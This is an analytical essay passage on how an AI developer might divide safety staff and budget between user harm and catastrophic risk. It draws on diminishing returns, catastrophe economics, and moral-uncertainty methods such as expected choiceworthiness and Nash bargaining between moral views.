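Fast-diminishing returns also limit how much very large stakes affect the division of staff. With a zero discount rate and a million-year future, catastrophic risk outweighed user harm by about 10,000 to 1, and the proportional rule assigned only 0.01 of a person to user harm. If the remaining harm is w/x, the marginal rule assigns about one person.

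### Why returns might be logarithmic

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Suppose a safety problem could take anywhere from 1 to 1,000 staff-years, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. The range contains about ten doublings, so each adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 staff-years helps as much as going from 10 to 20, but each additional staff-year achieves only a tenth as much.

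Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields that contain many disparate, one-off problems, and calls the result the "law of logarithmic returns". Much research on catastrophic risk seems to fit that description. But the Global Priorities Project gives a case where the law fails. If a task also has a repetitive part that is known to need 1,000 units of work, the first few hundred units cannot finish the task, however easy the rest of it turns out to be.

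Some work on user harm is repetitive, such as adding local crisis lines to a chatbot country by country. A team doing this knows roughly how much effort each country takes and gets some benefit from each. Its returns may be close to linear until it runs out of large countries, and then drop sharply. Unlike the proportional rule, the marginal rule can account for a different returns curve for each team.

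### Estimating the returns to each team

Based on the table's second column, a developer could estimate the curve by doubling a team twice and comparing the gains. If the second doubling prevents about as much harm as the first, returns are roughly logarithmic, and if it prevents half as much, they diminish faster. In practice, the model and its users would change in the meantime, so the developer would need to measure each new safeguard's effect separately.

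A developer can measure by experiment what the next unit of effort achieves against user harm. It could introduce a safeguard for a random half of its users first, then compare how well the model answers people in distress in each half. With 50,000 such conversations in each half, a fall in the rate of bad answers from 1% to 0.8% would be more than three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. A service as large as ChatGPT has that many conversations within days. Estimating the effect on deaths is harder, because the company rarely learns what a user did after closing the app. But a manager can at least see whether the tenth safeguard improved the answers less than the first.

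No such experiment could work for the invented catastrophe, so the developer has to rely mostly on capability tests, expert judgement and near misses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combines the first two. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study also found that screening synthetic DNA orders and adding safeguards to the models could bring the risk almost back to 0.3%.

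If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, removing the additional 1.2 percentage points of annual risk would prevent 1,200 expected deaths a year. This estimate of the stakes is useful, but it covers every safeguard at every company and DNA supplier together, so a manager still has to guess how many deaths one more person at one developer would prevent.

Experts may also be the wrong people to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of Active Site's randomised trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Forecasters also judged that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skills, a human-caused outbreak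 would be twice as likely. A developer could use such a judgement to estimate how much a test result changes the risk, though the judgement is itself a guess.

Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so a developer can count them. Suppose it records 20 a year in which a model gets past its safeguards, and thinks each had a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. That gives the example's yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and a team that halved the number of near misses would appear to halve the risk. But the 1 in 200,000 is a guess, and the team might have prevented only near misses that would never have ended in catastrophe. Better monitoring can also raise the count even when the risk is falling.

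Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a given amount of safety research removes. The paper models a regulator that promises both to keep a developer's monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay its models by no more than a year. On the assumed figures, putting all the developer's computing power into safety research halves the risk every 2.9 months. If the research were half as productive, no way of dividing the computing power could keep both promises.

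### The pull of what people can measure

A manager who has good evidence about one team and poor evidence about the other will tend to favour the first. Hindsight also discourages work on unlikely dangers. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of AI that might arrive soon. Even if 1% was a reasonable estimate at the time, people looking back after it fails to arrive will usually think the chance was close to zero. This makes it hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on a project that will probably look like a waste.

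Uncertain estimates still need to be discounted, because staff on catastrophic risk can overestimate their own effect for years without any result to correct them. Suppose most safety projects prevent about one expected death per person working on them. The manager has an accurate estimate of two for a project on user harm and a very rough estimate of three for one on catastrophic risk. If the likely error in the rough estimate is as large as the usual variation between projects, a standard statistical correction moves it halfway toward the average of one, so both projects are worth about two. Poor evidence justifies lowering the estimate from three to two, but a manager who funds only what the company can measure has in effect lowered it to zero.

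The same bias can distort work within user harm. A developer can easily test whether its model names a crisis line in reply to a single message. It is much harder to find out whether months of conversation have made someone more isolated, so a team that has to show results each quarter will probably work on the crisis-line replies.

### Why large risks need a joint assessment

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that assessing each project separately, and approving those whose benefits exceed their costs, can fail when the projects are large. In their simplest case, two catastrophes will certainly happen later unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Consumption, C, would be 1 without any catastrophe or spending. Wellbeing in each period is −1/C, so a further loss hurts more when people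 are already poor.

- Averting neither leaves consumption at 1 now and 0.25 later, and total wellbeing is −1/1 − 1/0.25 = −5.
- Averting one leaves 0.65 now and 0.325 later, for a total of −4.62.
- Averting both leaves 0.4225 in each period, for a total of −4.73.

If two catastrophes are identical and averting each costs 35% of consumption, society should avert exactly one. Each project is worthwhile when considered alone, because society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one catastrophe. But after society has paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of what is left and still costs 35%.

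Starting with the best project and adding others one at a time can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while averting either of the others is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan overall is to avert only the other two.

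They also let society reduce each risk by degrees. If the cost of further reductions rises steeply enough, society should follow a marginal rule and equalise the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost across the risks. That ratio has to be higher than if society faced only one risk. With a simpler cost function, in which each further step takes the same percentage of consumption, society should partly reduce at most one risk and either eliminate each of the others or leave it alone. This resembles the developer's corner allocation under linear returns.

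Using rough numbers for seven real dangers, Martin and Pindyck find that society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If they assume greater risk aversion, society should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They have plenty of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but rely on subjective estimates for other dangers, such as nuclear terrorism, and call the numbers speculative.

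One developer's safety budget is too small to make society noticeably poorer, so the effect in these examples hardly applies to it directly. But its staff are limited, which also makes the case for each project depend on the others. If the developer approved every project that was worth more than the salaries it required, it could run out of people before it reached the best ones.

### Early risks and late risks

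Diminishing returns also affect which catastrophic risks to work on first. People will have years to work on a danger that arrives in 2050, but only the present staff can do much about one that arrives next year. Cotton-Barratt therefore argues that, other things being equal, early risks deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

Writing in 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared work on human-level AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years later than the time of writing (L). If *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total work that people will have done by the time they need it, logarithmic returns give the relative value of one more unit of work:

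p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

The numbers are median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They thought the early case was less than a quarter as likely as the late one, but by their estimates work on it was still about three times as valuable, mainly because the late case would receive ten times as much work.

A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the total today keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each case, and work on the late case comes out about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt deliberately biased the two models in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. The guesses also vary enough to reverse the first result. With the lowest guess for the ratio of total work, 1.4 instead of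 10, the 3.3 falls to about 0.5.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to start early. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later AI model, so research at the start of a dangerous period protects people for longer. Computing power for customers is also worth more later, when it runs better models, so the developer gives up less by diverting it to safety early. The first point also implies that a manager applying the marginal rule should count how long each result will last. A fix that prevents one user death a year for five years is worth more than one that prevents three deaths this year and stops working when the next model replaces the current one.

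### How much to spend in total

The marginal rule can also help to set the size of the budget, by comparing safety with whatever else the money would buy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, does this for the United States. Society should spend until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the reduction in risk that the dollar would buy. Jones's main case assumes that:

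- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption per person.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. If future people together count as much as one more generation of the present size, it is 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the uncertain assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In Gilson (2026), Jones puts the right amount at no less than 1% of GDP, or more than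 $310 billion a year, which is far above present spending.

The weakest part is the assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve, which nobody has evidence for. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, the best amount to spend would fall to zero. Jones also asks what a whole country should spend. One company may choose a very different amount when most of the benefit goes to other people.

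Gan considers where a single developer should find more computing power for safety. Taking it from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from research on stronger models delays better services. Gan compares how much catastrophic risk is removed by taking it from each source, per unit of service that customers lose. In the main scenario, the developer should take it only from customers if they would receive more than about 64% of the computing power once the research is finished. Otherwise, the developer should take some from research too. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

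Neither model includes user harm, but Jones's assumption about returns can also be applied to dividing staff. In Jones's model, each additional dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining removable risk. Suppose both of the invented developer's teams work this way, with every 20 people halving the harm that remains. The last person on each team then prevents the same amount of harm when the two remaining harms are equal. This happens with about 18 people on user harm and 82 on catastrophic risk, which leaves about 53 expected deaths a year from each. If halving each harm took more than about 32 people, catastrophic risk would remain the larger harm even with all 100 staff working on it, so the marginal rule would assign nobody to user harm.

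## Dividing in proportion to belief in rival moral views

Two managers could agree on every estimate of harm and still divide the staff differently because they disagree about ethics. One might think that every death counts equally, so 900 expected deaths from catastrophe matter more than 100 from user harm. Another might think that a company should first protect the people its own product injures. A single manager may also be unsure which of these views is right.

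One way to deal with this uncertainty is a proportional rule that divides effort according to credence in each moral view. Suppose the manager of the invented developer has 70% credence in a view that favours preventing catastrophe (the catastrophe view) and 30% in one that favours present users (the user view). The rule then assigns 70 of the 100 staff to catastrophic risk and 30 to user harm.

### The case for splitting

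Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend a version of this rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. In their main example, Torn Up, Jane wants to give away her fortune. One moral theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and another that she should support local soup kitchens. After long thought, she still can't decide between the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they believe that many people share this intuition. The case favors dividing the money because soup kitchens neither promote nor hinder deworming, and because the stakes are high under both theories compared with Jane's other future decisions.

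The intuition that favors splitting resources between moral theories could be a bias. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd notes that investors tend to spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar people offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd says this seems irrational at first sight, but reports that the intuition about moral theories holds up much better on reflection. One philosopher's intuition is weak evidence, so the case for splitting depends largely on whether the alternatives are worse.

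### Expected choiceworthiness

The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for doing it. To calculate an action's expected value, the decision-maker weights its choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence in that theory and adds the results. They then choose the action with the highest total.

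Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the method to Jane. Suppose she has 60% credence in a theory on which each dollar does five times as much good when it goes to deworming, and 40% in a theory on which it does five times as much good when it goes to soup kitchens. If she spends *d*% of her money on deworming, the choiceworthiness of her donations is:

- Deworming theory: 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d
- Soup-kitchen theory: d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d
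- Expected total: 0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

The total rises with every dollar that goes to deworming, so Jane should give everything to deworming, for a score of 340. The 60/40 split scores only 308. Even if her credence were 51% in the deworming theory and 49% in the other, the total would still rise slightly with *d*, so she should still give deworming everything. This is because, as a commenter on *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* explains, maximising a linear objective always leads to a corner, which here means giving everything to one cause.

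Diminishing returns can produce a split. If each of the developer's two views assigned value only to its own aim, the stakes were equal and returns were logarithmic, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would also put 70 staff on one aim and 30 on the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard such agreement as a coincidence.

Supporters of the method argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Lloyd objects that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about rolls of a die. A gambler who maximises expected winnings over many rolls will almost certainly do better than one who follows another policy, because good and bad luck average out. Moral errors don't average out, because if the catastrophe view is mistaken, it is mistaken every time the developer acts on it.

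Expected choiceworthiness has the important advantage of accounting for how much is at stake. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* gives the example of a diner who slightly prefers meat to salad, but has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Choosing the salad seems right, because the possible wrong is much larger than the possible loss of pleasure.

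### Whether moral theories share a scale

These calculations assume that a unit of choiceworthiness means the same thing in both theories. Suppose the developer's two views also have five-to-one preferences, but that the user view's units are worth *k* times as much. If *x* staff work on catastrophic risk, the expected total is:

0.7(100 + 4x) + 0.3k(500 − 4x)

All 100 staff should work on catastrophic risk if *k* is below about 2.3, and all 100 should work on user harm if *k* is higher. So the manager has to judge whether neglecting a user is more than about 2.3 times as serious on the user view as neglecting catastrophic risk is on the catastrophe view, and it isn't clear what evidence could settle that.

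Some philosophers think such comparisons are possible. Lloyd discusses an argument by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord about two versions of utilitarianism. Under both, people should maximise total welfare, but only one includes the welfare of animals. It seems obvious to the three philosophers that saving a human life matters equally under both. Lloyd replies that it might matter more under the version that excludes animals, since human welfare is the only thing that matters there.

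Other pairs of theories are harder to compare. On one version of utilitarianism the goal is the highest total happiness, and on another it is the highest average. Suppose a unit of total happiness on the first theory counts as much as a unit of average happiness on the second. Raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness would then matter 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, which Lloyd finds implausible.

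A manager could instead put the theories on a common scale by making the gap between the best and worst available options equal for each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a difficulty with this in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. A grant-maker is unsure whether animals matter morally, and has four applications:

| Application | Value if animals count | Value if only humans count |
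|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker gives the two views equal credence and considers only the first three applications, disease eradication ranks first. Adding the rat experiments, which nobody would fund, widens the range of values on the animal view. This shrinks the differences between the other applications on the common scale and puts cash transfers slightly ahead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the grant-maker can avoid this by leaving out any option that is no better than another on either view and worse on at least one.

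### Where a simple split fails

Splitting by credence avoids the need for a common scale, but Kaczmarek and colleagues find two serious problems with it. One is that it gives no answer when the options are indivisible. In their version of the trolley problem, someone can save two strangers only by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. A person with 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it cannot split the decision in those proportions, because they must either push the man or not.

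Splitting can also be reckless, as their Mining Safari case shows. Ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. The decision-maker has equal credence in two views, one on which all the animals matter equally and one on which a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Blocking neither lets 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. Splitting the effort to partly block both shafts kills all the animals.

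| Action | Value if all count equally | Value if a canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Kaczmarek and colleagues give 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft, which doesn't match the number of survivors they describe, but this doesn't change the bargaining result below. The equal-weight view favours saving the canaries, and the other view favours saving the giraffes. Someone who divided the bricks between the shafts in proportion to credence would choose the action that both views rank last.

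A developer faces the same problems when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose a six-month test would show whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon. On the user view, the developer should release the model today, because it handles conversations with suicidal people much better than the old one. On the catastrophe view, the developer should wait. It must either wait for the test result or release the model without it. If it waited for 70% of the six months, it would keep the better model from users for over four months and still release it without the result.

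### A market between moral views

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a method called the moral marketplace, in which the decision-maker imagines a representative for each moral theory. Each representative owns a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in its theory, and wants whatever the theory ranks highest. The representatives can spend their shares separately or agree on a joint plan, but none will accept a deal that its theory ranks below what would happen without one (the disagreement point). In Torn Up, the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

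In another case, Jane has equal credence in a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their spending would cancel out. Both theories also see some value in bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets, their values are:

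- Pro-birth theory: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-birth theory: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, *f* and *c* are both one half and each theory gets a value of 0. If all the money goes to bed nets, each theory gets 3, so both representatives would accept that plan.

Usually there are several deals that both sides prefer to the disagreement point, and the method needs a way to choose among them. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, from the mathematician John Nash. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values that the two theories assign to a plan *a*, and let *d* be the disagreement point. Among the plans that both sides would accept, the solution is the one that maximises:

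(V₁(a) − V₁(d)) × (V₂(a) − V₂(d))

Multiplying the gains favours even deals. A deal that gives each side a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives gains of 2 and 6 scores only 12. Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- Changing the scale of one side's values makes no difference.
- No other available plan is better for one side and at least as good for the other.
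- Sides in identical positions get equal results.
- Removing an option that would not have won makes no difference.

The condition about scale means nobody has to compare choiceworthiness between theories. If one theory multiplied all its values by ten, every product would also be ten times larger, and the same plan would still be chosen.

### A trade over shared safety work

A developer can use this method to decide how much work should serve both aims. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a common monitoring system, that one person working on the system prevents 0.7 expected deaths from catastrophe and 0.6 user deaths a year, while a specialist on either problem prevents 1 death of that kind. Suppose also that returns don't diminish, and that only deaths from catastrophe count under one view and only user deaths count under the other.

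Without a deal, the 70 people assigned to the catastrophe view's work prevent 70 expected deaths, and the 30 assigned to the user view's work prevent 30. If one person from each team moves to the monitoring system, each team prevents 1 fewer expected death, but the move adds 1.4 by the catastrophe view's count and 1.2 by the user view's, so both views favor the trade.

The best deals have nobody working on user harm alone. With *s* people on the monitoring system and the rest on catastrophic risk, the product of the gains is:

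(100 − 0.3s − 70) × (0.6s − 30)

It is highest when *s* is 75. All 30 of the user view's people move to the monitoring system, and in return 45 of the catastrophe view's 70 people do too. The developer then prevents 77.5 expected deaths from catastrophe instead of 70, and 45 user deaths instead of 30.

If the two moral views' units of value are equal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would rule out this plan. A specialist on catastrophic risk would have an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67 for a person on the monitoring system, so all 100 staff would work on catastrophic risk alone.

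### Decisions that cannot be divided

When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory's representative a lottery ticket instead of a share of the resources. A representative's chance of winning equals the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and the winner decides what to do. Before the draw, the representatives can agree on an action that the decision-maker will take whoever wins. In Mining Safari, a fair draw between the two rescues is worth 15 on the equal-weight view and 7.5 on the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth more than the draw on both views, so the representatives agree on it.

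The developer's release decision can work the same way. Suppose the developer could also release the model today with help on advanced biology switched off. The table scores each option from 0 to 10 under each view.

| Option | User view | Catastrophe view |
|---|---|---|
| Release today | 10 | 0 |
| Wait four months, with the test unfinished | 3 | 0 |
| Wait six months and finish the test | 0 | 10 |
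| Release today without advanced biology | 7 | 8 |
| Lottery: 30% release today, 70% wait six months | 3 | 7 |

Both views rank the restricted release above the lottery, so their representatives would agree to it.

In the trolley case no deal is possible, and the lottery leaves a 10% chance of pushing George. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper's alternative is to skip the draw and take whichever action would be most likely to win it, which here means not pushing George. This seems better suited to a company, since few boards would release a possibly dangerous model because of a random number. But a view with 30% credence would then lose every indivisible decision in which it has nothing to trade.

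An older proposal, the moral parliament, has the representatives vote. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed a version in which a proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the votes, which encourages the representatives to compromise. As Kaczmarek and colleagues note, this closely resembles the lottery, but Newberry and Ord don't specify a formal model of the bargaining.

### One decision or several

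The results of bargaining depend on which decisions the representatives consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the work on extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people.

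If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the representatives have nothing to trade, and she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each side gives way on the question it cares less about. She then lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, an outcome worth 9 out of 10 on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that any choice of how many decisions to consider together is arbitrary, unless she plans her entire life at once.

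Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both questions at once, so she should. This reply helps less with a company, because a board can adopt a plan for one year or for five, and its ability to adopt either doesn't settle which it should use. The choice matters because under the five-year plan, the user view might get fewer staff in return for influence over a release three years away.

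Lloyd's property rights theory, an earlier account that also gives each moral view a share in proportion to its credence, allows contracts about future decisions. Suppose a decision-maker has equal credence in two theories, with 100 units of money now and another 100 later. The first theory places most value on a project available only now, and the second on a project available only later. Giving each theory half the money each time yields a value of 750 by each theory's measure. A contract that gives the first theory all the money now and the second all the money later yields 1,100 by each.

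The manager's credences may change before a contract comes due. Lloyd would then work out which contracts the representatives would have made if the manager had always had the present credences. This prevents the budget from being based on a view the manager no longer believes, but it makes any contract between the representatives less secure.

### What happens without a deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points. One is a lottery that selects each theory with a probability equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. Another assigns each theory the worst result it could get from the available options. They regard the choice of disagreement point as open and would judge it by whether it gives satisfactory results.

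Lloyd shows that the choice can matter even in a simple division of money. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the health theory is averse to risk, it will accept less than 60% of the money, only about half in Lloyd's example, to avoid the chance of getting nothing in the lottery. When each theory owns a share from the start, as in the moral marketplace, its attitude to risk doesn't reduce that share.

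Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another objection to their own bargaining approach. When values are linear, it ranks dividing a budget 70/30 equally with holding a lottery that has a 70% chance of giving everything to one side. People who like to split their donations generally wouldn't be as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their published conclusion is milder. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as calling bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

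Bargaining can also depend on how the manager groups moral views. Suppose the user view is divided into two views, each with 15% credence, that agree about every staffing decision. A simple split by credence still gives them 30 staff in total. But the Nash formula in the moral marketplace multiplies the gains of all the representatives, so the users' gain now counts twice. In the monitoring example, the best deal moves from 75 people on the shared system to about 83, although nobody's opinion has changed.

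Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by raising each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it. In the example, 65 people then work on the monitoring system however the manager groups the views. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the difference between the two formulas as unimportant for their purposes, but a developer should use Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, because with the other a manager could give a favourite view more influence by describing it as several views.

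Lloyd uses a different solution, Position Maximin, because the Nash formula requires theories to treat risk as expected utility theory does, and some don't. Position Maximin selects from the efficient deals that every side would accept. A deal's score for each side is the fraction of the other deals that the side does not prefer to it, and the solution is the deal whose lowest score is highest. In the monitoring example, the acceptable deals run from 50 to 100 people on the shared system, and the solution is the midpoint, 75.

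### Insensitivity to stakes

The condition about scale is the most serious difficulty for all these methods. Suppose the manager moves the full 30% credence in the user view to a version on which everything matters a hundred times as much. Expected choiceworthiness could reverse the whole allocation, but Lloyd's theory would leave it unchanged. Lloyd replies that such a version makes no sense, because there is no scale outside the theories on which to measure the difference.

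That reply is less convincing when the views differ over a number that makes sense on both. Suppose the catastrophe view counts every death equally, and that equal teams would prevent equal fractions of each harm, with constant returns. Without trades, its 70 staff would work on catastrophic risk whether the catastrophe caused 101 expected deaths a year or 900 million. At 99, they would move to user harm, and all 100 staff would then work on that. So a drop of two expected deaths can move 70 people, even though a drop of hundreds of millions moves nobody if the total stays above the threshold.

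Splitting effort by credence ignores stakes, which also protects against fanaticism. Suppose the manager has only 1% credence in a view on which all future lives count and extinction risk costs an expected million lives a year. If lives provide the common scale, this loss contributes 10,000 lives a year to the expected choiceworthiness calculation, enough to determine how the budget is spent. Under a split by credence, the view is allocated one member of staff.

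The protection is incomplete. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can still win the bargaining if the disagreement point is bad enough for the others. Splitting by credence also doesn't prevent fanaticism within a view. If the catastrophe view is fanatical, the 70 staff assigned to it could spend all their time on dangers with a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening.

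A moral view can still get more influence over the decisions that matter most under it, as Jenny's case shows, but only in exchange for influence over less important decisions. If every decision is important under a view, there are no minor ones to trade.

### Worldview diversification

The best-known practical use of a similar idea is in philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, divides its funding among several "worldviews". *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization worldview* quotes the organisation's definition of a worldview as a highly debatable set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Examples include a long-termist worldview, which judges grants by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects, and a near-termist worldview that focuses on people.

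Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky set out the approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). Open Philanthropy argued that diversification can maximise expected value under certain assumptions. It also suggested that people with different values would probably agree in advance to diversify if they didn't know which of them would get the money. Having staff who understand many causes also makes it easier to change direction later.

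These arguments don't imply that each worldview's share should exactly equal its credence. The argument from expected value depends on diminishing returns, and Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* suggests that giving ten times as much to one area might do only twice as much good. A funder persuaded by this argument should follow the marginal rule instead.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* accepts that a donor may sensibly focus on a single area if it is smaller or has more confidence in a particular worldview. Coefficient Giving itself announced in 2026 that it was urgently scaling up its work on AI and biosecurity, and had also committed $1 billion to the recommendations of GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities in global health.

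### When others already cover one side

Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and other organisations already have 900 people working on catastrophic risk and 100 on user harm. If the manager applies the 70/30 credences to the developer's own staff, 70 work on catastrophic risk. But if the aim is to divide all 1,100 people 70/30, 330 should work on user harm, so the developer should assign its whole staff to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues define the rule in terms of the decision-maker's own resources. That makes it easy to apply, but a moral view normally concerns the total harm that remains, whoever reduces it.

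A manager who splits effort out of aversion to making no difference can make this worse. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that someone with this attitude can end up with preferences that conflict with wanting the world to be better.

One conflict is that such a person can reject an option that is better at every level of risk. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether 10 people survive an accident or none do. An intervention would save 11 people if none would otherwise have survived, but would kill the 10 if they would have survived. This improves an even chance of 10 or 0 survivors to an even chance of 11 or 0. But a manager who looks only at the difference the intervention makes sees an even chance of saving 11 people or killing 10, and may refuse.

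The other conflict arises when many people face the same choice. Suppose that each of 10,000 managers can either save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option to be sure of making a difference, they save 10,000 people. If they all take the chance, they will almost certainly save far more, about 20,000 on average. This criticism applies to a manager who keeps 30 people on user harm mainly so that the safety team has some success to report each year, but not to someone who splits the budget as a fair compromise between moral views.

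Work by other organisations can also replace only some of what a developer does. If a rival publishes a better way to detect dangerous requests, the developer can use it and may need fewer people on that problem. But a rival's staff cannot retrain the developer's chatbot, answer its users' complaints, or decide whether to release its next model. A manager who wants to take other organisations' work into account therefore has to do so task by task.

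## What a developer owes its own users

Most of the calculations so far have counted every death equally, whoever dies. But people often have special duties to particular others, as a doctor has to a patient, because of what they have done or agreed to do. If users have claims of this kind that no total of expected harm can override, a developer must satisfy them before it compares 100 expected user deaths with 900 from catastrophe. (These figures, like all those for the invented developer, are illustrative.)

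### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide may leave one person to drown elsewhere, but they may not run over someone trapped on the road. By the same reasoning, it is wrong for a company to let its chatbot push some users towards suicide, even if its staff are busy saving more people from other dangers.

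But the developer may also help cause the catastrophe. If its model explains how to make a pathogen, the company contributes to the resulting deaths much as it contributes to a user's suicide. In both cases, someone else's decision comes between the model's answer and the death. The distinction therefore separates dangers the developer's own models create, whether for users or strangers, from dangers that come from elsewhere.

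Suppose the invented developer's models account for 600 of the 900 expected deaths from catastrophe, and rivals' models for the other 300. If the developer gives double weight to the harm it causes, user harm counts for 200 and catastrophic risk for 1,500. A proportional rule would then assign 12 of the 100 staff to user harm instead of 10.

### Reliance, profit and knowledge

A developer that presents its product as a source of advice is in a position similar to a lifeguard's. A lifeguard has a duty to watch the swimmers because they have stopped looking out for themselves, while a stranger on the beach may have no such duty. OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, stressing that it is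 no substitute for professional care.

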